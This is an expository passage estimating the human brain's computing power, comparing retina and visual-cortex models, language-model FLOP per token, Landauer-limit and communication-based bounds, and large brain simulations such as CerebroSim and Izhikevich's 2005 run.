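Even the mass of the retina is uncertain. Moravec put it at 0.02 grams and Sarpeshkar at 0.4 grams, which accounts for most of the range in that row. Moravec preferred to scale from the retina to the brain by mass and volume, arguing that the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed. Sandberg objected that the two tissues are built differently and preferred to scale by neuron count.

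Moravec's 10^9 also omits some of what the retina does. The retina adapts to changes in light, anticipates the path of moving objects, signals when an expected flash fails to appear, and suppresses vision during rapid eye movements. More recent estimates therefore use neural networks that predict the spikes of an animal's retinal ganglion cells in response to natural scenes. One such network, by Maheswaranathan and colleagues, predicts the output of salamander cells with a correlation above 0.7. The cells' own responses correlate at only about 0.8 when the same scene is repeated.

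This network takes about 2 × 10^10 FLOP to predict one cell's output for one second. Nearly all of that computation goes into processing the image, so predicting 2,500 cells would take only 2.24 × 10^10 FLOP/s. Carlsmith divides by 2,500 to get about 10^7 FLOP/s per cell, or 10^13 FLOP/s for a retina of a million cells, but says he has no clear way to choose how many cells to divide by. A typical experiment records 5 to 15 cells, and dividing by ten would give 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s for the retina, two hundred times as much. A second network, by Batty and colleagues, predicts primate cells and takes about 10^5 FLOP for each step of 0.83 milliseconds. If each cell needs its own copy of the network, the retina would take about 10^14 FLOP/s.

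The networks' figures are ten thousand to a hundred thousand times Moravec's. This may be partly because the networks predict the cells' spikes, while Moravec estimated only the computing needed to detect the edges and motion that the spikes convey. Carlsmith doubts that the retina's other functions explain the whole gap. He points out that an image classifier can name the objects in ten colour pictures a second, each 224 by 224 pixels, using about 10^10 FLOP/s. The salamander network uses twice as much on a black-and-white patch of 50 by 50 pixels. No one has yet tried to find the smallest network that would work, so the estimate of 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s for the whole brain is weak evidence that so much computing is needed. The estimate could still be too low, because the networks have been given only a narrow range of images and leave out adaptation to light.

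The retina also learns less than the rest of the brain, has fewer connections per cell, and sends signals mostly in one direction, while the cortex has many loops. These differences might mean that the cortex needs more computation for its size. But Moravec argued that evolution has probably packed more computation into the retina than into average brain tissue, because vision matters so much to survival. Several retina specialists whom Carlsmith interviewed were fairly sympathetic to scaling up from the retina.

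### The visual cortex

Carlsmith compares the visual cortex, which processes signals from the retina, with EfficientNet-B2, a neural network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. The right label is among the network's first five guesses about 95% of the time, roughly what a practised human annotator achieved on the same kind of test. The network takes 10^9 FLOP to classify an image. People can recognise about ten images a second, so running it at human speed takes 10^10 FLOP/s.

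There is some reason to think that such networks and the visual cortex work alike. Units in a network's early layers respond to edges at particular angles, as do neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to process what the eye sees. Cadena and colleagues used a classifier's internal features to predict the spikes of V1 neurons in monkeys, and accounted for 51.6% of the variation that the image could explain. But the image explained less than 15% of the variation in about half of the 307 neurons, and an average of 28% in the rest. Predicting half of 28% of the variation in half of the neurons amounts to about 7% of V1's activity. The remainder includes signals that have little to do with naming objects. In mice, for example, V1 activity also reflects how the animal is moving and where it thinks it is in a maze.

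Carlsmith therefore needs to know what share of the visual cortex's capacity goes into classifying images, and how much bigger the network would have to be to classify as well as a person does. EfficientNet-B2 takes in about 150,000 numbers per image, while the optic nerve has a million fibres, which suggests the network would have to be roughly 10 times bigger. Classifiers also do much worse on unfamiliar kinds of photograph. Their accuracy fell by 40–45 percent on ObjectNet, a test set designed to expose this weakness. A network called BiT-L copes better, though still imperfectly, and needs about 100 times the computation of EfficientNet-B2. Carlsmith's highest correction multiplies by another 10, a number he says he pulled out of thin air.

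He estimates that the visual cortex has 1–10% of the brain's neurons and V1 has 0.3–3%. In the middle case, multiplying 10^10 FLOP/s by a correction factor of 100 gives 10^12 FLOP/s for classification. If classification uses 1% of the visual cortex, it uses 0.01–0.1% of the brain, so the whole brain would need 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s.

| Case | Share of capacity used to classify | Correction for human-level accuracy | Whole brain, FLOP/s |
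|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% of the visual cortex | 10 | 10^13 to 10^14 |
| Middle | 1% of the visual cortex | 100 | 10^15 to 10^16 |
| High | 1% of V1 | 1,000 | 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

The highest result is 30,000 times the lowest. Uncertainty about the number of neurons contributes a factor of ten to that range, the correction a factor of 100, and the share a factor of about 30. Carlsmith calls his values for the correction and the share "very made-up". The network's 10^9 FLOP per image is the only precisely measured figure in the calculation, and it has little influence on the answer.

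The share may not be a meaningful quantity. Carlsmith compares estimating it to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. A wheelbarrow does move loads, but "at least a millionth" is not obviously a safe answer, because the question may make no sense. The results also depend on the choice of task. EfficientDet-D7, a network that also locates each object in the picture, needs 3 × 10^11 FLOP per image. Starting from that network, with the same shares and corrections, would make every result 300 times larger.

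Carlsmith still takes the calculation as weak evidence that his range of 10^13 to 10^17, which comes from counting synapses and spikes, is not far too low. The calculation could give a figure well above 10^17, but only if the classifier uses just a thousandth of the computation needed to do the work of 1% of V1.

### Speech and translation

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler applied the method to language. Baidu's Deep Speech 2 could transcribe speech about as accurately as people and needed roughly 10^9 FLOP/s to keep up with a speaker. If a listener uses more than 0.1% of the brain for this task, the whole brain's computing power is equivalent to less than 10^12 FLOP/s. Google's translation system of the time needed about 10^11 FLOP/s to translate one sentence a second. If translation uses 1% of the brain, the estimate for the whole brain is 10^13 FLOP/s.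 Kurzweil had earlier applied a similar method to software that locates sounds and estimated 10^14 calculations a second.

According to AI Impacts, Drexler concluded from several such comparisons that the brain's basic functional capacity is less than 10^15 FLOP/s. The speech and translation estimates are a hundred to a thousand times lower than this upper bound. Like the visual cortex estimates, they depend on an assumption about what share of the brain does the task. A person translating a contract draws on knowledge of law and business as well as language, so 1% could be far too small a share for the human task. A 2016 translation program did only part of that task.

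How much of the brain a task uses can also be a poor guide to how much computation the task requires. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers in one's head takes a great deal of neural activity, but a computer does it with one FLOP. Carlsmith thinks recognising objects is a fairer test, because evolution shaped the brain to spot food and predators, not to do long multiplication.

### The computing power of a language model

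Language models now do much more varied work than the systems Drexler considered. They read and write text in tokens (words or pieces of words). *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification* uses the standard rule for estimating how much computation this takes.

That paper (2026), about ways to verify what an AI system has computed, counts two FLOP per token for every active parameter, one to multiply and one to add. Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and the active ones are those it uses for a given token. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which a small routing network activates only a few blocks of parameters for each token.

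Kimi K3, whose developers publicly released its parameters in July 2026, is a large example. According to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), it has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them per token, drawing on 16 of its 896 experts. That makes 2.08 × 10^11 FLOP per token. The model's speed depends on the hardware and how many people share it, so the table below assumes 50 tokens a second, or very roughly 37 English words. The table also includes two smaller models, one from the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), built for a South Korean government project, and one from *K2-Horizon* (2026).

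| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | FLOP per token | FLOP/s at 50 tokens a second | Fraction of 10^15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 2.1 × 10^11 | 1.0 × 10^13 | 1/96 |
| A.X K2 | 688 billion | 33 billion | 6.6 × 10^10 | 3.3 × 10^12 | 1/300 |
| K2-Horizon 36B-A4B | 36 billion | 4 billion | 8 × 10^9 | 4 × 10^11 | 1/2,500 |

All three use far less than Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s. At the pace of ordinary speech, about three tokens a second, Kimi K3 would need about 6 × 10^11 FLOP/s.

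The rule is approximate. *How Sparse Probability Maps Shape Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) warns that active parameters do not translate directly into FLOP, partly because the count includes the table that turns tokens into numbers, where the model mostly just looks up entries. In A.X K2 that table has about 1.2 billion entries, under 4% of the active count, so the error is small. The rule causes a larger error by omitting attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the earlier ones. *Share More, Search Less* (2026) counts attention separately because its computation grows with the square of the text's length. For long documents, the true figure could be well above the one in the report's table.

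FLOP/s also understates the hardware that a mixture-of-experts model needs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that such a model must keep all its parameters in memory, including the idle ones. At one byte each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would fill 2.8 terabytes. If we count each synapse as one parameter, the brain still has roughly 36 to 360 times as many as Kimi K3.

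Shiller forecasts the number of minds from the total capacity of AI chips. Allowing each mind 10^13 FLOP/s, the figure for Kimi K3, instead of 10^15 would make that number a hundred times larger.

### What this says about the brain

Turning Kimi K3's 10^13 FLOP/s into a functional estimate for the whole brain requires knowing what share of the brain does the same work. If the share is 10%, the estimate is 10^14 FLOP/s; 1% gives 10^15, and 0.01% gives 10^17. Nobody has measured the share, and it is harder to define than it was for an image classifier because the model has a mixture of abilities. A language model can recall more facts than any one person and writes faster than anyone can speak, but it does not control a body, and its parameters stay fixed while it works.

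The models do show that some skilled work needs much less than 10^15 FLOP/s. The K2-Horizon model with 4 billion active parameters scored higher than Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has 55 billion, on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of software tasks carried out through a computer's command line, and used about a fourteenth of the computation per token. In the same comparisons, *K2-Horizon* reports that the closed model GPT-5.6 Luna was ahead on reasoning over long texts and on factual accuracy. Benchmarks also consist of tasks that someone has already defined and can score, and such tasks make up only part of most jobs.

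This bears on Christiano's suggestion that the brain's methods are close to the most efficient possible for some tasks, though it does not refute Carlsmith's 10^15. Suppose a model writes software as well as a programmer, using a hundredth of the computation of the programmer's whole brain. If programming needs the whole brain, the brain's methods for it are not close to the most efficient possible, but if programming occupies only 1% of the brain, the model and the brain may be equally efficient.

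Comparing rates can mislead when a machine works at a different speed from a person. Kimi K3 would need about 2.1 × 10^16 FLOP, before attention, to read a document of 100,000 tokens, or about 75,000 words. Because a model can process many input tokens at once, a large enough machine could do this in 20 seconds, running at 10^15 FLOP/s. A person reading 250 words a minute would take five hours. In that time, a brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s would perform 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP, nearly 900 times the model's total.

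Long or repeated attempts, however, increase the computation a system uses for a job. Suppose Kimi K3 writes a million tokens, mostly reasoning that no one reads, to finish a piece of work. At 50 tokens a second, this takes about five and a half hours and 2.1 × 10^17 FLOP, again leaving out attention. At 10^15 FLOP/s, a person who did the job in the same time would use 96 times as much. But some systems run many attempts in parallel and keep the best. *Share More, Search Less* adds up the computation for every request such systems make. If the job took a hundred attempts of that length, the system would use slightly more computation than the person, although each copy of the model would still run at only 10^13 FLOP/s.

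## Estimates from physical limits and from communication

Physics sets a minimum energy for some of the steps in a computation, so the brain's 20 watts limits how many of those steps it can take each second. A limit estimate converts that maximum into FLOP/s. It doesn't require counting synapses or guessing what share of the brain recognises photographs, so it is a useful check on the other methods. A communication estimate infers the brain's computing power from how much information moves between its parts, based on how much computing power usually accompanies that much communication.

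Some physical limits are too high to be useful for estimating the brain's computing power. Carlsmith cites a calculation that a one-kilogram, one-litre computer could perform at most 5 × 10^50 operations a second, and its memory would resemble a thermonuclear explosion. The limit he applies to the brain is much lower because it accounts for the brain's energy supply.

### The minimum energy to erase a bit

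In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information has an unavoidable energy cost. A bit is a choice between two states, such as 0 and 1. To erase it, a device must end up in the same state whichever one it started in. Two possible states become one, so the memory's entropy, which measures how many states it could be in, falls by k ln 2. Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, and ln 2 is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow total entropy to fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much as the memory loses. Heat Q released into surroundings at absolute temperature T raises their entropy by Q/T, and therefore

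Q ≥ kT ln 2.

The brain operates at about 310 kelvin (37 °C). At that temperature, erasing one bit takes at least 1.38 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.693, or about 3 × 10^-21 joules. Twenty watts can therefore erase at most 7 × 10^21 bits a second.

Most physicists accept Landauer's principle, and several experiments appear to confirm it, including a 2012 experiment with a microscopic particle in a trap with two resting places. Applying the principle to the brain is less straightforward. The physicist Jess Riedel told Carlsmith that the relevant temperature is that of the blood and skull, not the outside air, because the brain sheds its heat through them. Perhaps 40% of the brain's energy goes to housekeeping such as making proteins, and excluding this lowers the limit to about 4 × 10^21. Another physicist, David Wolpert, thought a rigorous version of the calculation would require a large research project.

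Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, calculates 1.6 × 10^22 operations a second from the same 20 watts, using a minimum energy of 1.3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature. That value equals kT multiplied by the base-10 logarithm of 2 (0.301), so he probably used the wrong logarithm. Using the natural logarithm (0.693) lowers his result by a factor of 2.3.

The corrected limit also tightens one of Sandberg's comparisons. He divides the total among 100 billion neurons with 8,000 synapses each, so under the corrected limit each synapse could erase about 8 million bits a second. If a computer with the brain's energy budget ran one Hodgkin–Huxley model per synapse, at 1.2 million FLOP/s each, it could erase only about seven bits per FLOP.

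### From erased bits to FLOP/s

An ordinary FLOP takes two numbers and produces one. If each number has n bits and the computer keeps neither input, it erases at least n bits. Real circuits erase more while computing the answer. Carlsmith cites a study of digital multipliers in which the most efficient design erases 8n² bits per multiplication. Today's chips erase roughly one bit each time a transistor switches, and a multiplier contains thousands of transistors. The table shows how many operations per second 20 watts would allow at body temperature under each assumption. The last row assumes that every transistor switches once.

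| What the circuit erases | Bits per 8-bit operation | Limit, 8-bit | Bits per 32-bit operation | Limit, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the n bits lost between inputs and output | 8 | 8 × 10^20 | 32 | 2 × 10^20 |
| 8n² bits, the most efficient multiplier design | 512 | 1.3 × 10^19 | 8,192 | 8 × 10^17 |
| One bit per transistor in an ordinary multiplier | about 3,000 | 2 × 10^18 | about 21,600 | 3 × 10^17 |

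Even the lowest of these is above 10^17 FLOP/s, the top of the range Carlsmith estimated by counting synapses and spikes, so the limit method does not narrow that range. It does help test the highest estimates. Simulating every neuron with a seven-layer network like the one Beniaguev and colleagues trained would take 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. With 32-bit numbers, this would erase at least 6 × 10^22 bits a second, about ten times what 20 watts allows. The brain therefore can't be performing those operations the way a conventional computer would.

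### Computing without erasing

The figures in the table are limits on the brain only if its operations resemble FLOPs. Carlsmith extends his bridge analogy to explain why. Suppose every brick needs a pound of mortar, and the builders of the old bridge used at most 100,000 pounds. If the bridge is brick, 100,000 bricks are enough to build another, but if it is steel, the amount of mortar is a poor guide to how many bricks would replace it.

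The brain could avoid the limit through reversible computing, which erases no information. For example, a program that adds two numbers and keeps one of them alongside the sum can recover the other by subtraction. In theory, any computation can consist entirely of such steps. Intermediate results pile up in memory, but the program can copy out its answer and then run backwards to clear them. Carlsmith understands the extra time and circuitry required to be fairly modest.

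The number of bits erased is also a poor measure of how hard a problem is. David Wallace, another of Carlsmith's interviewees, gave the example of factorising the product of two primes. Each such product has exactly one pair of prime factors, so factorising it loses no information and in principle need not erase any bits. But a conventional computer would need a great many FLOP to factorise a large one.

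Two of the people Carlsmith interviewed nevertheless expected the brain to erase a lot of information. Riedel pointed out that perception throws information away. Trillions of photons reach the eye, but the person may only need to know whether to dodge a rock to the left or the right. Jared Kaplan, also a physicist, expected roughly one erased bit per operation in most computing systems. Christiano was less sure, and suggested that brains might have relied on reversible mechanisms from the start if evolution had access to useful ones.

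Carlsmith finds the evidence from the brain's physical machinery more persuasive. Reversible computing saves energy only if the hardware wastes almost none, and neurons waste a lot. A spike in the cortex uses about 2.4 billion ATP molecules, each of which releases about 25 kT when broken down, for a total of 6 × 10^10 kT. Neurons also rely on diffusion, which always increases entropy, and have to boost their signals above the noise. Michael Frank, who works on reversible computers, saw no sign that biology does what engineers in his field are trying to do, though he thought the brain might have some nearly reversible processes.

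Christiano was very confident that the brain needs at least ten ATP molecules to do as much useful computing as one FLOP. Since 20 watts supplies at most about 2 × 10^20 of these molecules a second, matching the brain would then require no more than 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. This argument doesn't use Landauer's principle. Carlsmith concludes that matching the brain is very unlikely to require more than 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s, but he relies largely on the judgement of the experts he consulted and does not regard the figure as a hard physical limit.

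This limit does not apply to the computing power needed to simulate a brain. Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for simulating metabolism, 10^25 FLOP/s, is more than a thousand times higher. The two figures are compatible because simulating a chemical reaction can take far more arithmetic than the reaction contributes to thought.

### Estimating computing power from communication

Graph 500, a benchmark for supercomputers, measures how fast a computer can move data. The computer searches a large random network of points joined by links, spreading outwards from a starting point. Its score is the number of links it follows each second, or traversed edges per second (TEPS).

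A brain can't run the traversed edges per second (TEPS) benchmark, so AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* estimates its score by treating the brain as a graph, with neurons as the points, synapses as the links, and each spike through a synapse as one traversal. Multiplying 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses by 0.1 to 2 spikes a second gives 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS. Sequoia, the record-holding computer in November 2014, reached 2.3 × 10^13 TEPS, slightly above the bottom of that range. At the prices of the time, matching the brain's communication would have cost $4,700 to $170,000 an hour.

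The comparison assumes that following one link is equivalent to delivering one spike and that the shape of the network matters little. The benchmark's networks have about 32 links per point, whereas a neuron has thousands of connections. The networks are also random, which should make them harder to search than a brain, where many connections are local. AI Impacts leaves out communication inside neurons, so its figure could be too low.

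To convert TEPS to FLOP/s, AI Impacts compared the two scores for eight leading supercomputers and found a fairly steady ratio of 500 to 600 FLOP/s per TEPS, as Carlsmith reports. If brains have the same ratio, their computing power is about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

AI Impacts presents its TEPS figure as a relatively independent complement to estimates of the brain's computing. The FLOP/s figure derived from it is less independent, because it starts from the same count of spikes through synapses as the mechanistic estimate. It then allows 500 to 600 FLOP for each spike through a synapse, while Carlsmith allows 1 to 100. The larger allowance comes from the ratio of computing to communication that engineers chose for eight supercomputers, and that ratio changes. Christiano noted that traditional processors did less computing for each unit of communication than newer chips.

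Christiano's own comparison, which Carlsmith reports but did not check, measures communication in bytes per second. Christiano estimated that a spike carries about 10 bits, and that the brain moves about 10^11 bytes a second between nearby neurons and 10^9 over long distances. A V100 chip moves 10^12 bytes a second to and from its memory and 3 × 10^11 to other chips. If the brain had the same ratio of computing power to communication as the V100, its computing power would be no more than the V100's 10^14 FLOP/s.

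Comparing memory instead of communication gives a very different answer. A V100 holds 3 × 10^10 bytes, so storing one byte per synapse would take 3,000 to 30,000 V100s, which together would perform 3 × 10^17 to 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s. The two comparisons differ by a factor of 3,000 or more, which is good reason to give this method little weight.

### How much of the brain's energy moves signals

In their energy audit of the cortex, Levy and Calvert (2021) assign 3.5 watts to communication and only 0.1 watts to computing, a ratio of 35. Sharma, who relies on their work for his own brain figure, puts communication at about 95% of neural energy. If only 0.1 watts goes to computing, Landauer's principle limits it to 3 × 10^19 bit erasures a second.

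The ratio of communication energy to computation energy depends heavily on where computation is taken to begin. Howarth and colleagues estimate that spikes use 16% of the cortex's energy and synapses use 44%. *Predictive coding is a consequence of energy efficiency in recurrent neural networks* also notes that estimates for mammals commonly give synapses the larger share. If the work of synapses counts as computation, communication uses about a third as much energy as computation. A ratio of 35 requires counting nearly all the synapses' energy as communication, which leaves little to count as computation except what the receiving cell does with its inputs.

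Chips also use a lot of energy to move data. Adding two 32-bit numbers may take about 20 femtojoules (2 × 10^-14 joules), while fetching them from memory can take 1.3 nanojoules, roughly 64,000 times as much, according to *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*. By Lennie's figures, firing a cortical spike and delivering it to thousands of synapses uses about 0.26 nanojoules, a fifth of the energy of that fetch.

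The brain's layout helps limit the energy it uses for communication. *Making BREAD* describes how the brain packs its wiring in three dimensions, with many local connections and few long ones. The long fibres make up about half the brain but use less energy than the tissue that holds the cell bodies, because they have few ion channels along their length.

### How close the brain comes to the limit

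In his essay *Brain Efficiency* (2022), Jacob Cannell argued that the brain is near the practical optimum. Critics have disputed his treatment of wiring energy and noise, and what counts as an operation.

The answer to that last question can change the estimate by a factor of millions. Sandberg uses a mathematical study of simple model neurons, which found that a network loses about one bit of information per spike. At one spike a second in each of 10^11 neurons, the brain would lose about 10^11 bits a second. The table compares this count with others, using the corrected minimum of 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit.

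| What counts as erasure | Bits per second | Minimum power | Brain's 20 W as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit per spike | 10^11 | 3 × 10^-10 W | 7 × 10^10 |
| 1 bit per spike through synapse, at 10^14 a second | 10^14 | 3 × 10^-7 W | 7 × 10^7 |
| 8 bits per FLOP, at 10^15 FLOP/s | 8 × 10^15 | 2.4 × 10^-5 W | 8 × 10^5 |
| 512 bits per FLOP, at 10^15 FLOP/s | 5 × 10^17 | 1.5 × 10^-3 W | 1.3 × 10^4 |

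In every row, the brain uses at least ten thousand times the minimum. Sharma also puts the gap at about a factor of a million, but warns that a FLOP and a bit operation are different units. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) argues more generally that such comparisons mean little without a definition of what the system includes and which energy use counts. It treats Landauer's limit as a conceptual reference point and recommends comparing machines by the useful information they process per joule on a fixed task.

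The brain could still be near a practical optimum, because kT ln 2 is the minimum for erasure alone. Random thermal motion disturbs any signal whose energy is close to kT, so a reliable device needs a stronger signal, and transmitting it also takes energy. Saving energy was an evolutionary advantage, and some biological processes are very efficient. Protein synthesis uses only about ten times the Landauer minimum, according to a study Carlsmith cites. But he also cites an estimate that synapses and neurons use 10^5 to 10^8 times the thermodynamic minimum per bit. Wolpert considered the spike wasteful, since it takes very complicated machinery to pass on what may be a single bit.

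The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much of this energy any fast, reliable network of the brain's size would have to spend. Showing that the brain is near the optimum would require calculating the least energy needed to send signals over its distances at its speed and error rate, which Landauer's principle doesn't provide. The brain's low power compared with present chips doesn't show that it is near the optimum either, because the chips may themselves be far from optimal.

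### A claim of 79% efficiency

Ma and Guo (2025), in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, claim that the brain has almost reached the Landauer limit. They model groups of neurons as spheres that store information in repeating patterns of spikes, and estimate that a brain built this way could hold 7.48 × 10^18 bytes and perform 6.24 × 10^18 FLOP/s. In their calculation, each FLOP erases 128 bits, so the brain erases 8 × 10^20 bits a second and needs at least 2.37 watts under the Landauer limit. This is 79% of the 3 watts they say the brain uses for computing and communication.

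The final step is correct, but the FLOP/s figure is very doubtful. Ma and Guo derive it from the storage capacity by assuming that the brain works through its entire memory every 50 milliseconds. The capacity depends on the shortest time difference that neurons can distinguish. For this they use the Planck time, 5.39 × 10^-44 seconds, which they describe as the physical limit of time. A spike lasts about a millisecond, roughly 10^40 times longer. They acknowledge that the true biological limit is unknown and suggest it may lie between attoseconds and picoseconds (10^-18 to 10^-12 seconds).

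The 79% figure also requires their "aggressive" assumption that the brain arranges its spheres in nested layers. In their conservative version, which still uses the Planck time, the brain stores 8.24 × 10^15 bytes. The same formulas then give 7 × 10^15 FLOP/s and an efficiency of 0.09%. With Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s, the efficiency would be about 0.01%.

Ma and Guo also estimate computing power from spikes, and get up to 1.72 × 10^18 FLOP/s by assuming that neurons fire 1,000 to 2,000 times a second, the fastest rate that the recovery time after a spike allows. At 0.1 to 1 spike a second, their method gives roughly 10^13 to 10^15 FLOP/s, the lower half of Carlsmith's range. A model that exaggerated the brain's computing power by the right amount would also produce the 79% that they take as support for their model of the brain.

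### How far ordinary chips can improve

Chips also use far more energy than the Landauer limit, the minimum for erasing a bit, which is 2.87 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) gives the energy to switch a transistor as about 10^-17 joules. That is about 3,500 times the limit, which the paper rounds up to 10,000. Carlsmith gives a larger gap for digital computers as of 2020, 10^5 to 10^6 times the limit per erased bit, and reports an expectation that progress will level off between 10^3 and 10^5 times the limit. On these figures, the remaining room for improvement in conventional chips could have been anywhere from none to a factor of 1,000. His figures are rough because he read them off a chart in a 2017 talk by Frank that drew on a 2015 industry roadmap.

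Engineers can also save energy by erasing fewer bits per operation. Under the 8n² rule, a 32-bit multiplication erases 8,192 bits and a 4-bit one erases 128, so moving from 32 bits to 4 reduces the minimum energy 64-fold without changing the transistors. Sharma lists a 2026 accelerator with a peak of 2.5 × 10^13 4-bit operations per joule. At that peak, each operation uses 4 × 10^-14 joules, about 100,000 times the minimum for a multiplier that erases 128 bits.

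Whether chips could match the brain's power use depends on how much computing the brain is assumed to do. In 2015 the physicist Lawrence Krauss wrote that a computer with the capability of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, a trillion times the 10 watts he attributed to the brain. Closing that gap would take 40 doublings in efficiency, or about 120 years at one doubling every three years. Sandberg replied that efficiency had been doubling every 1.57 years, which would shorten the time to 63 years. He also calculated that 10 terawatts, at the 25 nanojoules an average computer of the time used per operation, implies 4 × 10^20 operations a second, more than most estimates of the brain's capacity.

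Doubling energy efficiency forty times from 25 nanojoules per operation would reduce the energy to about 2.3 × 10^-20 joules, enough to erase only eight bits at room temperature. If the brain needed 4 × 10^20 operations a second, ordinary chips would probably never perform that many on 10 watts. A requirement of 10^15 FLOP/s would allow 10^-14 joules per operation on 10 watts, a quarter of what Sharma's 2026 accelerator uses at its peak.

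## Brain simulations and brain-like chips

Since 2005, researchers have simulated networks with as many neurons as a human brain. These simulations show directly how much hardware it takes to reproduce neural activity at a chosen level of detail. Some writers have used them to estimate how much power an artificial brain would need, and one widely repeated estimate is 2.7 billion watts. Engineers have also built chips that work more like neural tissue, hoping to use far less power.

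### Networks the size of a brain

Izhikevich finished one of the earliest simulations of this size on 27 October 2005. According to his own account, quoted in *Simulation of Large-Scale Brain Models*, it had 10^11 neurons and almost 10^15 synapses. It represented 300 by 300 millimetres of cortex and parts of the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that exchanges signals with the cortex. The model produced alpha and gamma rhythms, two kinds of wave also recorded in living brains. It left out plasticity, the changes in synapses that accompany learning, according to a text from his institute reproduced in Acamedia's *Large Brain Simulations*.

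Simulating one second of activity took 50 days on 27 processors, so the simulation ran 4.3 million times slower than real time. Each processor ran at 3 billion clock cycles a second, so together they completed about 3.5 × 10^17 cycles. If each cycle performed roughly one operation, a real-time version would need about 3.5 × 10^17 operations a second, a little above the top of Carlsmith's range. Some of those operations regenerated the network's wiring at every time step.

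In 2013 a team used 82,944 processors of Japan's K computer to simulate 1.73 billion neurons and 10.4 trillion synapses, about 1% of the brain's network. Medical Design Briefs' *Supercomputer Used to Create Giant Neuronal Network Simulation* reports that simulating one second of the network's activity took 40 minutes, 2,400 times slower than real time. Dice's *Supercomputer Launches Worlds Largest Neuronal Network Simulation* (2013) explains that the researchers connected the neurons at random because they wanted to test the machine, not to learn about the brain. They hoped that exascale computers, which perform about 10^18 operations a second, would make larger simulations possible within a decade.

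A computer of that class has since run a full-size network. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes (individual computers) of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. The simulation used simple integrate-and-fire neurons and synapses that never change.

A simulation on Japan's Fugaku supercomputer has fewer cells but more detail. The University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025) describes a simulated mouse cortex with 26 billion synapses in 86 connected regions. It models each neuron's branches and the electrical signals across its membrane. The simulation has about a ten-thousandth as many neurons as CerebroSim, but Feng and colleagues put its computing rate at 7.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s, nearly a third of their own simulation's rate.

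Press coverage of JUPITER, a German exascale machine, has gone further than the published results. Futurism's *Computer Brain* says a team showed that JUPITER could run a network the size of the human cortex, with 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. The underlying paper, *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025), reports a largest run of 230 million neurons on 1,024 graphics chips (GPUs) of Leonardo, an Italian supercomputer. To predict what larger machines could do, the team had four GPUs each build their share of a bigger network, without simulating any activity, and measured the memory and time this took. The cortex-sized figure for JUPITER is extrapolated from such tests. The network would also fall short of a whole cortex, because the paper puts 35 trillion connections at about 10% of the human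 total, which makes 100 trillion less than a third.

| Run | Neurons | Synapses | Detail | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich, 2005 | 10^11 | almost 10^15 | spiking neurons, no learning | 27 processors |
| K computer, 2013 | 1.7 × 10^9 | 1.0 × 10^13 | spiking neurons, random wiring | 82,944 processors |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku, 2025 | 9 × 10^6 | 2.6 × 10^10 | branching neurons with membrane signals | 145,728 nodes |
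| Leonardo, 2025 | 2.3 × 10^8 | 2.6 × 10^12 | single-point neurons, random wiring | 1,024 GPUs |
| CerebroSim on LineShine, 2026 | 8.6 × 10^10 | 10^14 | single-point neurons, no learning | 18,432 nodes |

Neither Feng and colleagues nor the university's announcement of the Fugaku run gives the machine's power draw or how much slower than real time it ran. Golosio and colleagues give a speed for a smaller model, which covers 32 vision-related areas of a macaque monkey's cortex with 4.13 million neurons and 24.2 billion synapses. Simulating one second of activity took about 15 seconds on 32 V100 chips. If each chip drew 300 watts, that used 144,000 joules. Scaled by synapse count to 10^14 synapses, simulating a second of human brain activity at this level of detail would use about 6 × 10^8 joules, so a real-time simulation would draw about 600 million watts.

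### Idle arithmetic and missing memories

The 18,432 LineShine nodes have a combined peak of 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, over two thousand times Carlsmith's best guess for a brain. The simulation sustained 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s, about 1% of the peak. Fugaku's mouse cortex simulation used less than 2% of that machine's rated speed. Spikes cause much of this gap. Messages between LineShine's processes averaged 357 bytes, while network links approach full speed only with packets of several thousand bytes. When a spike arrives, the program must also update neurons scattered across memory, and it does very little arithmetic on each. A computer that simulates neurons therefore needs a peak speed far higher than the speed the simulation sustains.

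Memory is the other constraint on brain simulations. Ananthanarayanan, Esser and colleagues at IBM (2009) filled 144 terabytes of memory with a network of 8.87 trillion synapses, or about 16 bytes per synapse. At that rate, a human brain's 10^14 to 10^15 synapses would need 1,600 to 16,000 terabytes.

Izhikevich's method saves memory by regenerating connections instead of storing them. When a simulated neuron fires, the program feeds the neuron's identifying number into a random-number generator, which produces the same list of target neurons and weights every time. In a test on part of the CerebroSim network, this method and a more compact index together cut memory use to 22% of the original. NVIDIA reports that James Knight and Thomas Nowotny of the University of Sussex used the method to fit the macaque model on a single GPU.

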